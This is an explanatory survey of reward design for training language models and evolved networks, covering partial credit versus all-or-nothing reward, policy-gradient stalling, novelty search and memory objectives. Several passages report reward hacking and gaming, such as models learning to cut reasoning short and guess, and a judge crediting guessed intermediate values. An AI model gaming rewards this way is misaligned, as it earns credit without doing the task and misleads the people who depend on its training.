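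Potential-based shaping can't reverse an order in this way, because it shifts every policy's total equally. Progressive point matching gives the same rewards as potential-based shaping until an attempt ends, but the two differ when the attempt fails. With a final potential of 0, shaping would subtract all the reward it had given for progress, so all failed attempts would have the same total. Fu and colleagues let failed attempts keep their points. This gives up the guarantee for imperfect policies, but it lets the score distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which a model that never succeeds needs.

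### How much signal partial credit adds

A policy gradient is estimated from a sample of attempts, so it is noisy. Fu and colleagues compare rewards by their signal-to-noise ratio, the average size of the estimate divided by its standard deviation. They assume that a model reaches each of n points with probability p once it has the prerequisites, independently of the other points.

With all-or-nothing reward, the ratio of the average estimate to its standard deviation is proportional to p^(n/2). Only a fraction p^n of attempts earn anything, so the average shrinks roughly like p^n and the standard deviation like the square root of that, p^(n/2). If p is 0.5, going from 10 points to 20 makes the ratio 32 times smaller. Averaging over more attempts improves the ratio only with the square root of their number, so the longer problem needs about a thousand times as many attempts to reach the same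 ratio.

If each attempt instead gets a single score for the fraction of points it reached, the ratio falls only as 1/√n under certain conditions on the graph, and doubling the number of attempts makes up for doubling the number of points. This score is still noisy because it credits every part of the attempt for successes elsewhere in it. Crediting each segment only for its own progress removes much of that noise. The ratio grows with √n for n independent subproblems and stays roughly constant for a chain in which each step needs the one before. In the worst graphs, where reaching one unlikely point opens up many others at once, the ratio falls as 1/√n even with credit by segment.

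The researchers tested these predictions by training small Qwen3 language models on two tasks with checkable steps. One was a series of separate arithmetic puzzles, and the other was a series of operations on a matrix, each using the result of the previous one. On both tasks, the models learned faster with progressive point matching than with all-or-nothing reward, and the gap widened as the series got longer.

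A third task, GSM-Infinite, consists of artificial word problems that take n operations to solve. Here the model wrote one continuous answer, and a second language model counted the points it had reached by the end of each of four segments. The success rates after 400 million tokens of training were:

| Reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the model before training) | 0.134 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
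| all-or-nothing | 0.684 | 0.084 | 0.091 |
| point matching, one score per attempt | 0.758 | 0.334 | 0.089 |
| point matching, paid by segment | 0.652 | 0.415 | 0.191 |

All-or-nothing reward worked well on the short problems, even beating per-segment reward. The model already solved 13% of these problems, and some attempts in most groups would succeed. On problems with 16 operations, all-or-nothing reward barely improved on the untrained model, while per-segment reward reached 41.5%.

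The point-matching rows include some all-or-nothing credit, because Fu and colleagues added a reward for a correct answer to the reward for progress. At 24 operations, the progress reward alone gave a success rate of 0.063, hardly better than no training. The correct-answer reward alone gave 0.091, and the two together gave 0.191. The researchers attribute the difference to the model having to learn how to format an answer and finish it within the length limit.

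The clearest case for partial credit comes from 382 mathematics problems that a Qwen3 model had failed to solve in any of 16 unaided attempts. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt, the model's success rate in training was zero. All-or-nothing reward made about 0.2% of attempts usable for training, while progressive point matching made about 95% usable. When tested with about 16,000 tokens per attempt, the model trained with all-or-nothing reward solved 0.4% of the problems per attempt, the same as before training, and the model trained with progressive point matching solved 3.5%. With eight attempts per problem, they solved 2.3% and 14.8%.

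Removing the rule that gives full credit for a correct answer also lowered the success rate over eight attempts from 14.8% to 9.3%. A version that gave credit for points only in the order of the reference solution reached 3.2%, so a large part of the benefit came from letting the model find its own route.

A longer token limit in training didn't clearly help. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the model learned to cut its reasoning short and guess, and its success rate over eight attempts was 12.5%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the shorter limit prevented this because the model couldn't finish, so it could earn reward only by making progress. But their proof doesn't apply under the shorter limit, since no policy can reach the answer with certainty.

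On problems the model could sometimes solve, partial credit mattered less. After training on a broader mathematics collection, the model solved 45.9% of held-out problems per attempt with progressive point matching and 44.1% with all-or-nothing reward. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 53.5% with point matching and 56.0% with all-or-nothing reward.

All these results depend on a reference solution for every problem. In the mathematics experiments, stronger Gemini models wrote the solutions, so the method was passing on guidance about problems that another system could already solve. It can't give partial credit on a problem that no one has solved. For programs, designers can get partial credit more easily by using the pass rate, which is the fraction of a problem's tests that a program passes. However, a test checks the program's behaviour, not a step towards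 the solution.

The practical scoring is also looser than the proof. Under the instructions for building the graph, the language model must not let a final answer stand in for specific derivations. In the accompanying worked example, a correct final answer alone can earn at most nine of the ten points. An unusual but correct solution may therefore earn less than full credit for progress.

The judge marks a point as reached if the attempt contains the right result, and it is instructed to ignore whether the reasoning was sound. A model that guesses an intermediate value correctly gets the same credit as one that derives it.

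## The case for paying only for complete success

Fu and colleagues let failed attempts keep their points so that a model that never succeeds has something to learn from. But the same points can hinder a model that occasionally succeeds. If it often produces a mediocre answer and rarely an excellent one, credit for the mediocre answer can delay its shift to the excellent one, even though the excellent one scores higher. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long. They also found cases in which a language model learned more when partly correct answers earned nothing.

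### How a policy gradient moves probability

Policy gradient methods train a model that assigns a probability to every possible output. In the simplest version, the model has one adjustable number for each output, called a logit. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Increasing one logit therefore makes that output more likely and all the others less likely.

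Write π(y) for the probability of output y, r(y) for its reward and V for the average reward over everything the model might produce. The difference A(y) = r(y) − V is the output's advantage. If training follows the gradient of V in very small steps, each logit changes at the rate

dθ(y)/dt = π(y) · A(y).

The advantage determines whether the logit rises or falls. The probability appears because each output affects the average in proportion to how often the model produces it. The logit of a common output with a small advantage can therefore rise faster than that of a rare output with a large one. Rare outputs have little influence even if the training method computes the gradient exactly, without sampling.

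### How a common answer outgrows a better one

Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five outputs. The best earned 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8 and the other three earned −1. In one run the best output started with a probability of 0.05 and the mediocre one with 0.5, which makes the average reward exactly 0. The logits then start to move at these rates:

| Output | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Growth of logit |
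|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| mediocre | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| each of the three bad ones | −1 | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 |

The mediocre output's logit grows eight times as fast as the best output's. An output's probability rises only if its logit grows faster than the probability-weighted average logit, which is growing at 0.135. So the best output becomes less likely, even though it has the largest advantage and its logit is rising.

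If the mediocre output earns −1 like the bad ones, the average reward falls to −0.9 and only the best output has a positive advantage. Its logit grows at 0.095 while the weighted average falls, so its probability rises from the first step.

If the mediocre output earns credit, these equations put it at about 97% after 240 updates and the best output below 1%, at the learning rate of 0.1 that Shang and colleagues used. Without that credit, the best output passes 50% within about 100 updates. The delay was shorter when the best output started at 10% or 15%.

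Once the policy has settled on the mediocre output, its rewards barely vary, so it has little to learn from. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expected gradient vanishes in this situation, even if the model's average reward is far from the best possible. If the bad outputs have disappeared and the best output has a probability of 1%, it needs about 2,700 updates to become as likely as the mediocre one, compared with about 25,000 if its probability is 0.1%.

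However, the variance of the reward is initially higher with credit for the mediocre output (0.82) than without it (0.19), so low variance isn't the initial cause of the problem. Partial credit gives the learner a stronger signal at first, as its defenders argue, but here that signal leads the learner towards the mediocre output, and the variance then collapses.

The bad outputs keep the trap closed. They hold the average reward below 0.8, which gives the mediocre output a positive advantage. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give the condition for the best output to gain on a mediocre one that already has nearly all the probability:

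π(best)/π(bad) ≥ (r(mediocre) − r(bad)) / (2·(r(best) − r(mediocre))).

With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must be at least 4.5 times as likely as all the bad ones together. The bad outputs become less likely only slowly, because the rarer they get, the less their low reward changes their own logits. The threshold also rises as the mediocre reward approaches the best one, reaching 9.5 at a mediocre reward of 0.9, so giving more credit for close answers makes the trap worse.

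In Mei and Osband's example, three outputs earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy initially chooses them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. An ordinary policy gradient drifts towards the 0.9 output and needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

### What the theorem guarantees

*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) had already described a "softmax gravity well", which makes training sensitive to where it starts. The paper analysed how slowly a policy escapes a suboptimal output that already has a high probability, but did not determine how concentrated on such an output a policy would become during training.

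Shang and colleagues answer this with a theorem about a simplified model, in which training on one output does not directly change the logit of any other. The model has one best output, one mediocre output with a reward above 0, and several bad outputs that all earn the same reward of 0 or less. The best output starts out rare. The total starting probability of the bad outputs is between 5% and 10% of the mediocre output's reward, so if that reward is 0.8, the total is between 4% and 8%.

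Write π for the starting probability of the best output. The theorem compares how long training takes to bring the average reward within a fixed small distance of the maximum:

- If the mediocre output earns its mediocre reward, the time is at least of order π^(−14/13).
- If the mediocre output earns the minimum, the time is at most of order π^(−1).

As π approaches 0, the difference between the two times grows without limit. For the slow case, the proof first shows that the best output keeps losing probability at least until the mediocre one has probability within order π^(14/13) of 1. It then shows that the gradient there is so small that escaping takes time of order π^(−14/13). In the fast case, every output except the best has a negative advantage throughout, so no other output competes with it.

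The guarantee is weaker than "arbitrarily long" suggests. The exponents differ by only 1/13, so making the best output a million times rarer increases the guaranteed ratio of the slow time to the fast time by a factor of less than three. Because of the constants, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and a target within 0.1 of the maximum, the lower bound for the slow case exceeds the upper bound for the fast case only when π is below about 10^−78.

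The theorem also applies only under narrow starting conditions. With these rewards, the best output must be rarer than about one in a million, and the mediocre one must already have more than 90% of the probability. The simulations started well outside this range and still showed the delay, so the effect is broader than the theorem, but the evidence for a delay at ordinary probabilities comes only from the simulations.

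### Stalling and reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when maximizing the reward produces bad results by the designer's own standard. This can happen when a bad output earns more reward than the best one, as when Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle earned more by riding in circles than by reaching its goal. More training makes hacking worse because the learner gets better at earning reward for the wrong behavior.

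Training can stall even when the best output earns the highest reward, taking too long to reach that output. If the designer wants only full success, half credit for a half-right answer is an error in the reward. Shang and colleagues show that such an error can slow learning even when it is too small to cause hacking.

Potential-based shaping and the progress rewards of Fu and colleagues come with guarantees about optimal policies. These guarantees do not limit how long a learner may spend on a mediocre policy along the way, so the learner can still stall.

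Reward hacking and stalling short of a full solution can look alike in practice. *COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write code over several turns, dropped a reward equal to the pass rate because models kept generating partly correct programs. The paper calls this reward hacking, but a fully correct program would still have received the highest reward, so stalling describes it at least as well.

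Small amounts of partial credit are often harmless. An output whose reward is below the current average has a negative advantage, so it generally doesn't gain probability. For example, a model that already averages 0.6 is unlikely to settle on an answer that scores 0.5. The risk of settling on a partial answer is greatest when that answer is much more common than the full-credit one and most other answers score lower than both.

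### When the mediocre answer leads to the best one

A real network does not adjust each output separately. Training it to produce one answer also changes the probability of similar answers. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each output a list of features, φ(y), and computing its logit from those features and a shared set of parameters. The logit then changes at the rate

dθ(y)/dt = Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

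where the sum runs over all outputs z, including y itself, and θ(y) is again the logit. The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is positive when two outputs share features and negative when their features conflict.

They repeated the simulation with the same rewards and starting probabilities but with different degrees of similarity between the best and mediocre outputs. They also gave the best output a longer feature vector than the others, which speeds up its own growth. The initial rates are:

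| Inner product of best and mediocre | Growth of best logit | Growth of mediocre logit |
|---|---|---|
| −1.06 | −0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 1.06 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

When the mediocre and best outputs had conflicting features, every increase in the mediocre output's probability lowered the best output's, and the policy stalled even longer than when their features were unrelated. When the two shared features, making the mediocre output more likely also made the best one more likely, and training reached the best output without stalling.

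Either effect can decide whether training succeeds. For some starting policies with conflicting features, the average reward under partial credit never rises above the mediocre output's reward, even though parameters exist that would make the best output almost certain. If the two outputs are similar enough, withholding credit from the mediocre output can push the best one down too and keep the policy from ever getting close to the maximum reward.

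Whether to reward a partial success therefore depends on how much it shares with a complete one. In Avida, rewarding XOR was useful because a program that performed it was one operation away from EQU. Rewarding a partly correct answer doesn't help in this way if the model produced it by an unrelated method, even if its score is close to the maximum.

### Two constraints, one much easier

To test the idea on language models, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow pairs of instructions. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each. With partial credit, a response received 0.5 for each constraint it satisfied, while with binary reward it received 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 1,000 steps, each with 16 prompts and 96 responses per prompt.

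In one pair of constraints, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Before training, the model was much more likely to satisfy one of these constraints than the other. It learned only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with binary reward. In another pair, the response had to contain exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The model started with similar chances of satisfying each constraint, and both rewards worked well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern with other pairs.

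With binary reward, the model learned both constraints of the lopsided pair in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest. A designer who has no use for half-right answers might still prefer those odds to a model that reliably learns only the easy constraint, since they can rerun the training. Partial credit is the safer choice if half-right answers are useful.

The luck is in how often the model happens to produce a full success. If it satisfies both constraints once in 1,000 responses, a group of 96 contains a success about 9% of the time, which gives one or two useful groups per step. At one in 100,000, the whole run would produce only about 15 successes if the model did not improve, and the model would learn nothing from most steps.

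The model did not always stall when it was much more likely to satisfy one constraint than the other. In two further pairs with this imbalance, it learned both constraints quickly with partial credit. One pair required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required an opening verb and a count from 10 to 50 that printed only multiples of 7. With binary reward, the model learned both constraints in only one of these pairs.

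Suppose a model could independently adjust its probability p of satisfying the easy constraint and its probability q of satisfying the hard one. Partial credit would raise the logit for the hard constraint at the rate 0.5·q(1 − q), and binary reward would raise it at the rate p·q(1 − q). Binary reward would be faster once p exceeded one half, but at most twice as fast, and learning under partial credit would not stall. This suggests that severe stalling requires something more, such as a conflict between the model's usual way of satisfying the easy constraint and any way of satisfying the hard one. The experiments did not measure such conflicts.

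Shang and colleagues also chose to report pairs that showed representative behaviour, so their results show that partial credit can stall a language model, but not how often it does. The theory covers only a single prompt and exact gradients, although simulations with sampled outputs gave similar results.

### When binary reward has nothing to work with

This argument assumes that the model sometimes succeeds. On the mathematics problems that Fu and colleagues selected for difficulty, binary reward did not improve the model. It never produced a better answer, so mediocre answers were not keeping it from one.

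Shang and colleagues accept this limit. They cite work by Yiyou Sun and co-authors on models that almost never produced a fully correct answer at the start of training. These models did better when trained with partial credit first and then binary reward than with binary reward throughout. This order makes sense if partial credit helps the model reach its first full successes and binary reward then removes the incentive to settle for partial ones. The switch has to come after those first successes but before the model learns to favor partial answers so much that it stops producing full ones.

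Another remedy leaves the reward alone and changes how the learner uses it. Mei and Osband analyse an update rule that weights each output by its advantage and by how improbable it was. An improbable success gets more weight, and an improbable failure gets less. The extreme version ignores outputs with a negative advantage, so the bad outputs can no longer reinforce the mediocre one. A milder version escaped much faster than the ordinary policy gradient on the example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1.

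They proved that the time to leave the neighbourhood of a mediocre output, or for the best output to become as probable, grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two outputs' starting probabilities. But their bound is also inversely proportional to the total probability of all the other outputs, so a policy that puts almost all its probability on the mediocre output may still escape slowly. The proof requires separate parameters for each situation. When situations share parameters, as in any neural network, the rule can settle on a suboptimal policy, as they showed with a counterexample. In a test on images of handwritten digits, a neural network trained with the rule still recovered from bad starting points faster than one trained with the ordinary gradient.

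### Guessing and recall

Shang and colleagues did not study memory, so applying their theory to the copy task is an inference. On that task, guessing would be the common, mediocre output and recall the rare, excellent one. A constant guess of 0 earns far more under the thresholded score than garbled outputs do. If a network usually guessed and occasionally recalled, policy-gradient training could therefore raise the probability of guessing faster than that of recall.

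The value of partial credit would also depend on how similar the partial solution's mechanism is to the full solution's. A network can output a constant 0 without using the tape, so training it to do so would not strengthen the connections that write and read. A network that recalls one vector already uses those connections, so credit for that partial success could help it towards full recall.

The argument applies much less to the evolved networks of Merrild and colleagues, because selection has no equivalent of the factor π(y). Networks that score 1 double in number each generation relative to guessers that score 0.5, however rare they are, according to Goldberg and Deb's growth equation. Ignoring mutation and chance, one such network among 499 guessers would grow to half the population in about nine generations.

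Some forms of reinforcement learning behave the same way. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) relates the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update, to equations from evolutionary game theory. In one standard form of those equations, each round multiplies every option's share by e to the power of its value, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. With values of 1 and 0.8, the better option's share grows by 22% per round relative to the other's, so it overcomes a tenfold disadvantage in 12 rounds.

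So an evolutionary search is unlikely to pass over a network with working recall once it has produced one. Producing one is the difficult part, and rewarding only complete success would make it harder.

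## The case for selecting new behaviour instead of higher scores

Partial credit and binary reward both measure success at the task and differ only in how much success they require. Some neuroevolution researchers argue that rewarding task success in any form is likely to mislead the search for abilities such as learning and remembering. They propose breeding from networks that do something no earlier network has done, even if those networks score low.

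### Deceptive scores

A score is deceptive if early improvements in it lead the search away from the solution. *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022) describes a simple maze with a deceptive score. An obstacle blocks the direct path to the exit, so the agent has to move away from the exit to get round it. At every time step the agent loses points equal to its distance from the exit, and it gains 10,000 points for reaching it.

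Suppose one agent heads straight for the exit and gets stuck at the obstacle, two units away. Over 500 steps it loses about 1,000 points. Another agent has learned the first half of the detour and stops five units from the exit, so it loses about 2,500. Selection favours the stuck agent, although the other is closer to learning a route that works. The 10,000 points make no difference, because neither agent receives them.

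A second version of the maze subtracts one point per step, so every agent that fails to escape scores −500. This score gives no guidance, but it isn't deceptive, because the two agents score the same.

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) argues that deception becomes more likely as goals become more ambitious. A score for progress does not necessarily reward the stepping stones, the intermediate forms from which a solution develops. For example, a simulated two-legged robot falls over on every early attempt, so a score for walking misses any improvement in how it swings its legs. Designers can get round this with a series of graded tasks, but Lehman and Stanley object that this requires detailed knowledge of the problem. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) adds that the usual remedies for deception leave its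 cause, the objective itself, in place.

### How novelty search works

Their alternative, novelty search, keeps the evolutionary algorithm and replaces the fitness function with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is. The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a set of numbers that records what the candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this can be as simple as the place where it ended up. The designer also chooses a distance between descriptions. The novelty of candidate x is then its average distance to the k most similar behaviours:

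ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i), for i from 1 to k,

where μ_i is the i-th nearest neighbour of x. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past behaviours. In the 2008 version, a candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. *Searching for / utilizing diversity*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution*, describes another version that adds candidates at random with a low probability. Without an archive, a behaviour that had died out could count as new again, and the search could go round in circles.

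In a maze, the first robots run into a wall and stop. A robot that runs into a different wall earns a high novelty score, whether or not it is closer to the exit. Once the search has tried the ways of hitting nearby walls, a robot has to avoid them to do something new. Eventually one reaches the exit, although the search never rewarded getting closer to it.

Lehman and Stanley used NEAT to evolve robots in a deceptive maze. Novelty search, which selects for new behaviour, found successful robots in significantly fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In harder mazes, novelty search almost always succeeded, while the search that rewarded closeness almost always failed.

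NEAT protects unusual networks by grouping networks into species, but it groups them by genes, which are a poor guide to behaviour. Two networks with the same neurons listed in a different order behave identically, while changing a single neuron can make a robot turn left instead of right. Novelty search rewards differences in behaviour directly.

### Why a fixed route can beat unfinished learning

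Researchers often study the evolution of learning in a T-maze. The agent starts at the foot of a T, moves up to the junction and turns left or right. One end holds a reward, which sometimes moves to the other end, and the agent makes many trips through the maze during its lifetime. An agent that can learn changes the strengths of its own connections in response to what it finds, so it can follow the reward. But an agent may also do well without learning, by always turning the same way.

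Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009), in *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn*, argue that evolution tends to settle on such fixed habits when learning adds only a little to fitness, because the habits are easier to improve at first. They tested this in a T-maze that they could make more or less deceptive.

How often the reward moves is one thing that can make such a maze more or less deceptive. Suppose an evaluation consists of 20 trips, each worth 1 if the agent finds the reward and 0 otherwise. The reward starts on the left, and in some evaluations it moves to the right after ten trips. One agent always turns left. A flawless learner also starts on the left, and changes sides after its first trip without a reward. An unreliable learner follows the same rule but turns the wrong way on a tenth of its trips. Their average rewards per trip are:

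| Agent | Reward moves in every evaluation | Reward moves in one evaluation in ten |
|---|---|---|
| always left | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| unreliable learner | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| flawless learner | 0.95 | 0.995 |

With these numbers, the unreliable learner scores higher than the fixed route only if the reward moves in more than about 22% of evaluations. Its advantage is large if the reward moves in every evaluation. If the reward moves in only one evaluation in ten, evolution would have to produce a nearly flawless learner in one step to gain anything, and the gain would be less than 0.05.

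Novelty search significantly outperformed fitness-based search in the adjustable maze. Risi and colleagues explain that agents that learn behave differently from agents that don't, and novelty search can use this difference even when their rewards are similar. In *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search*, Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010) analysed further runs and found that novelty search discovered behaviours that could serve as stepping stones to learning, while fitness-based search missed them.

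Fitness-based search sometimes does evolve agents that learn. In a foraging experiment from 2007, Soltoggio and co-authors selected agents for the reward they collected in an environment where the rewards varied. Fitness stayed flat for about 1,000 generations of 100 agents, until one network happened to evolve a weak form of learning. This gave it an advantage, and evolution then improved the learning quickly. The T-maze becomes deceptive when weak learning scores worse than a good habit, so the case against selecting for fitness is strongest for tasks in which a habit already earns most of the reward.

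### Communication and memory

Lehman and Miikkulainen (2014), in *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*, extended the argument to two other abilities. They made three versions of the T-maze, in which agents had to communicate, remember or learn. All three abilities need neural circuitry that "doesn't help until it works" (lecture slides, *From Low-level Control to High-level Strategy*).

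In the memory version, an agent receives a signal A or B, then a signal X or Y, and only then starts to move. The reward is on the left after A and X, and on the right after the other three combinations. The agent therefore has to store both signals and use them together at the junction.

If the four combinations of signals are equally likely, an agent that always turns right finds the reward on 75% of its trips. An agent that remembers only the first signal and turns left after A gains the trips with A and X but loses those with A and Y, so it also finds the reward 75% of the time. The same is true of an agent that remembers only the second signal and turns left after X. Remembering just one signal therefore adds nothing to the score, and an agent that does so unreliably scores lower than one that always turns right.

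In the communication version, an agent can send a signal at the end of one trip and receive it at the start of the next. Its network is otherwise reset between trips, so the signal is its only record of where the reward was. The agent benefits only if it sends the signal, receives it and turns the right way in response.

A small example shows how novelty search can reward part of this. Suppose each agent is described by how often it turns left when the reward is on the left and how often it turns left when the reward is on the right. The reward is on each side half the time. The archive already holds many agents that always turn left and many that always turn right, and an agent's novelty is its average distance to its three nearest neighbours.

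| Agent | Left turns, reward on left | Left turns, reward on right | Average reward | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always left | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| always right | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| always away from the reward | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| always towards the reward | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The agent that always goes to the wrong end scores zero, so fitness-based selection would remove it. But it already sends a useful signal and responds to it, so it only needs to reverse that response, much like the programs that performed XOR in Avida. Novelty search gives this agent the same score as one that has solved the task.

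Lehman and Miikkulainen found an ancestor of this kind. Fitness dropped many times in the lineages of successful agents from the novelty runs, and one stepping stone to communication was an agent that went to the opposite corridor in response to some of the signals. Fitness-based search mostly produced agents that always turned the same way and succeeded in fewer than 20% of trials. Novelty search succeeded in about 79% with communication, 81% with memory and 57% with learning. The lecture slides point out that a network that changes its own connections usually damages what already works, which may be why learning is the hardest of the three.

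The success rates are stronger evidence than the ancestry. Novelty search never selects for fitness, so its successful lineages would contain drops in fitness even if none were necessary. Lenski and colleagues tested more directly whether a drop was necessary by reversing a harmful mutation in Avida.

On the website Picbreeder, people evolve images by choosing the ones that interest them. *Searching for / utilizing diversity* recounts how users arrived at a picture of a skull through images that looked like a crescent moon, a comet, a drop on water and a mask. When researchers tried to evolve the same skull by scoring images on their closeness to it, the results approached its general shape but lacked most of the details. Closeness can therefore be a poor guide even to a picture that evolution has already produced. However, the researchers chose the skull after Picbreeder's users had found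 it, so the example does not show that undirected search is a good way to find a particular picture.

### Choosing what counts as different

Novelty search needs no measure of progress, but the designer still has to decide which differences in behaviour matter. In the example above, the description recorded the agents' turns separately for each reward location. If it had recorded only the total share of left turns, an agent that always found the reward would have looked the same as one that alternated between left and right, and the search would not have favoured the first over the second.

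According to the textbook chapter, behaviour descriptions are especially hard to design for recurrent networks and other networks with a memory, because their actions depend on past as well as current inputs. One remedy is to learn the description from tasks that are already solved, adapting it until it captures how the best agents behave, and then use it to search for solutions to new tasks in the same domain. This is practical for a series of similar mazes, but a designer who wants the first network with a new ability has no solved examples to learn from.

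On the copy task, the obvious way to describe a network's behaviour is by the sequence of bits it outputs. With this description, novelty search would give a network no more credit for storing vectors it never reads back than Merrild and colleagues' fitness function did.

A better description would record how much each recited bit changes when the designer flips the corresponding input bit. All networks that guess without using memory would then look alike, because their answers don't depend on the input. A network whose memory weakly affects its answers would stand out. A network that writes without reading would still look like a guesser unless the description also included the tape. But if the designer has to specify the mechanism in that much detail, it might be simpler to reward writing to the tape directly.

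Lehman and Stanley argue that a search without a goal need not wander for ever, because a task limits the number of possible behaviours. A vast number of networks can control their maze robot, but the robot always ends up somewhere in the same maze, so the search only has to cover the places where the robot can stop.

Selecting for new behaviour can work well, as an experiment with a wheeled robot and seven lights shows. When the robot drives onto a light, one or two others come on, and the goal is to turn on the last one. The robot's fitness depends on how soon it reaches that light, so a robot that never reaches it scores zero. When the researchers instead rewarded new combinations of lit lights, evolution quickly found the full sequence. Seven lights allow at most 128 combinations, and the combinations also record the steps towards the goal. Describing behaviour by which lights were lit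 therefore gave evolution much of the guidance that partial credit for each light would have given.

The recited bits on the copy task allow far more useless variety. With nine-bit vectors, a network can repeat any of 512 vectors at every step without using its memory, and each counts as new when it first appears. If the vector may also change from step to step, there are vastly more possibilities. Most simple networks could produce only a few of them, but the novelty score would not favour recall over another arbitrary pattern.

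### Combining novelty with reward

Novelty search also gives little reward for perfecting a solution it has already found. On the copy task, a network that outputs 0.9 for every 1 and 0.1 for every 0 has learned to recall the sequence, but it is far from the 0.999 that Merrild and colleagues required. A network that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 would be more accurate but behave almost identically, so it would gain little novelty. A closeness score is useful at this stage because only accuracy still needs to improve.

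Hybrid methods reward both novelty and success. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) combined these two goals with evolution strategies, which try many slightly altered copies of a network and move its parameters towards those of the better copies. Of the paper's three algorithms, NS-ES rewards novelty alone, and NSR-ES gives novelty and reward equal weight. NSRA-ES shifts weight towards novelty when performance stops improving during training and back towards reward when it improves again.

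The researchers tested the algorithms on Atari video games and on simulated robots that had to walk around a deceptive trap. Ordinary evolution strategies had got stuck in local optima, where every small change lowers the score. The new algorithms avoided these and performed better. The networks were much larger than those in the T-maze experiments, so the benefit of novelty is not limited to small networks. But the robots' trap resembled a maze, where a designer can describe behaviour by position. The tests did not show how to describe the behaviour of a network that is supposed to remember.

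A hybrid can also use success to decide which new behaviours to build on. In the textbook chapter's example, a population of points has to cross a rectangle with several claw-shaped areas of rising fitness, separated by areas of zero fitness. To reach the next claw, the search has to combine the best points from different toes of the current one. Neither selecting for fitness alone nor selecting for novelty alone did much better than random search. A method that kept the best points in different places and recombined them did much better, because fitness improved the points within each toe while novelty stopped the population from gathering in a single toe.

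## The case for rewarding the mechanism itself

Some researchers take a more direct approach than novelty search and reward memory itself. They add a second score that rises when a network holds useful information, even if its answers are still no better than guesses.

In *With a little help from selection pressures*, Ollion, Pinville and Doncieux (2012) proposed rewarding memory itself in evolved robot controllers, which had mostly been reactive, responding only to what the robot senses at the moment. They shared novelty search's premise that task fitness may not reward the stepping stones to a cognitive ability, but they kept the task score and added a "helper-objective" for memory. This objective makes no assumption about how a controller stores information, which reduces the bias towards a particular solution. They tested it on a T-maze task that required both navigation and working memory,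 and studied its effects on performance and generalization.

In *Discovering Gated Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*, Rawal (2018) applied a similar idea to LSTM networks. Reward is sparse and deceptive in tasks that need deep memory, so he added a second objective, maximizing the information stored in the network. According to the thesis abstract, neuroevolution with this objective found powerful memory solutions.

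### Measuring a memory without saying where it is

A designer can measure memory without prescribing its form by asking how much the network's internal state reveals about the world. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, use a quantity called R, for representation:

R = I(E : M | S).

E is the state of the environment, M is the network's internal state, and S is what its sensors currently show. I is shared information, measured in bits. R is therefore the information the network's internal state holds about the environment beyond what its sensors currently show. A reactive network has an R of zero.

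In the copy task, E would be the input sequence and M would include the tape. If the tape held ten random nine-bit vectors, R would be 90 bits during the recital, regardless of where the vectors were on the tape. Storing each vector twice would not increase R, because the second copy adds no information about the input. A reward based on the number of writes would also count the second copies.

Schossau and his co-authors multiplied each agent's task performance by R or by one of several other measures of its network, such as its size or how densely it was connected. In one task, agents had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, which takes memory because the agent has to work out a block's path. In earlier work, only about 10% of populations had found an optimal solution to this task, and the rest usually got stuck at about 80% of the maximum fitness. The other task was to produce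 long, random-looking sequences using deterministic rules.

They report that multiplying by such a measure made evolution faster and raised the share of runs that ended with perfect agents, provided the measure was well chosen. Their explanation is that a mutation that improves a network's internal processing often has no immediate effect on performance, so the population can lose it by chance. If the mutation also raises R, selection preserves it until a later mutation uses it. On the copy task, this would help the network that writes every vector to the tape but has no connection for reading them back.

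### Two objectives in one maze

The benefit of an added objective depends on its definition of memory and on how the algorithm combines the objective with the task score. Lehman and Miikkulainen's two-signal T-maze, where the reward is on the left only after A and X, shows both effects. Suppose again that all four signal combinations are equally likely and the view at the junction is always the same. The table gives R with the environment defined either as the signals themselves or as only the side the reward is on.

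| Agent | Finds the reward | R for the signals | R for the reward's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| remembers nothing, always turns right | 75% | 0 | 0 |
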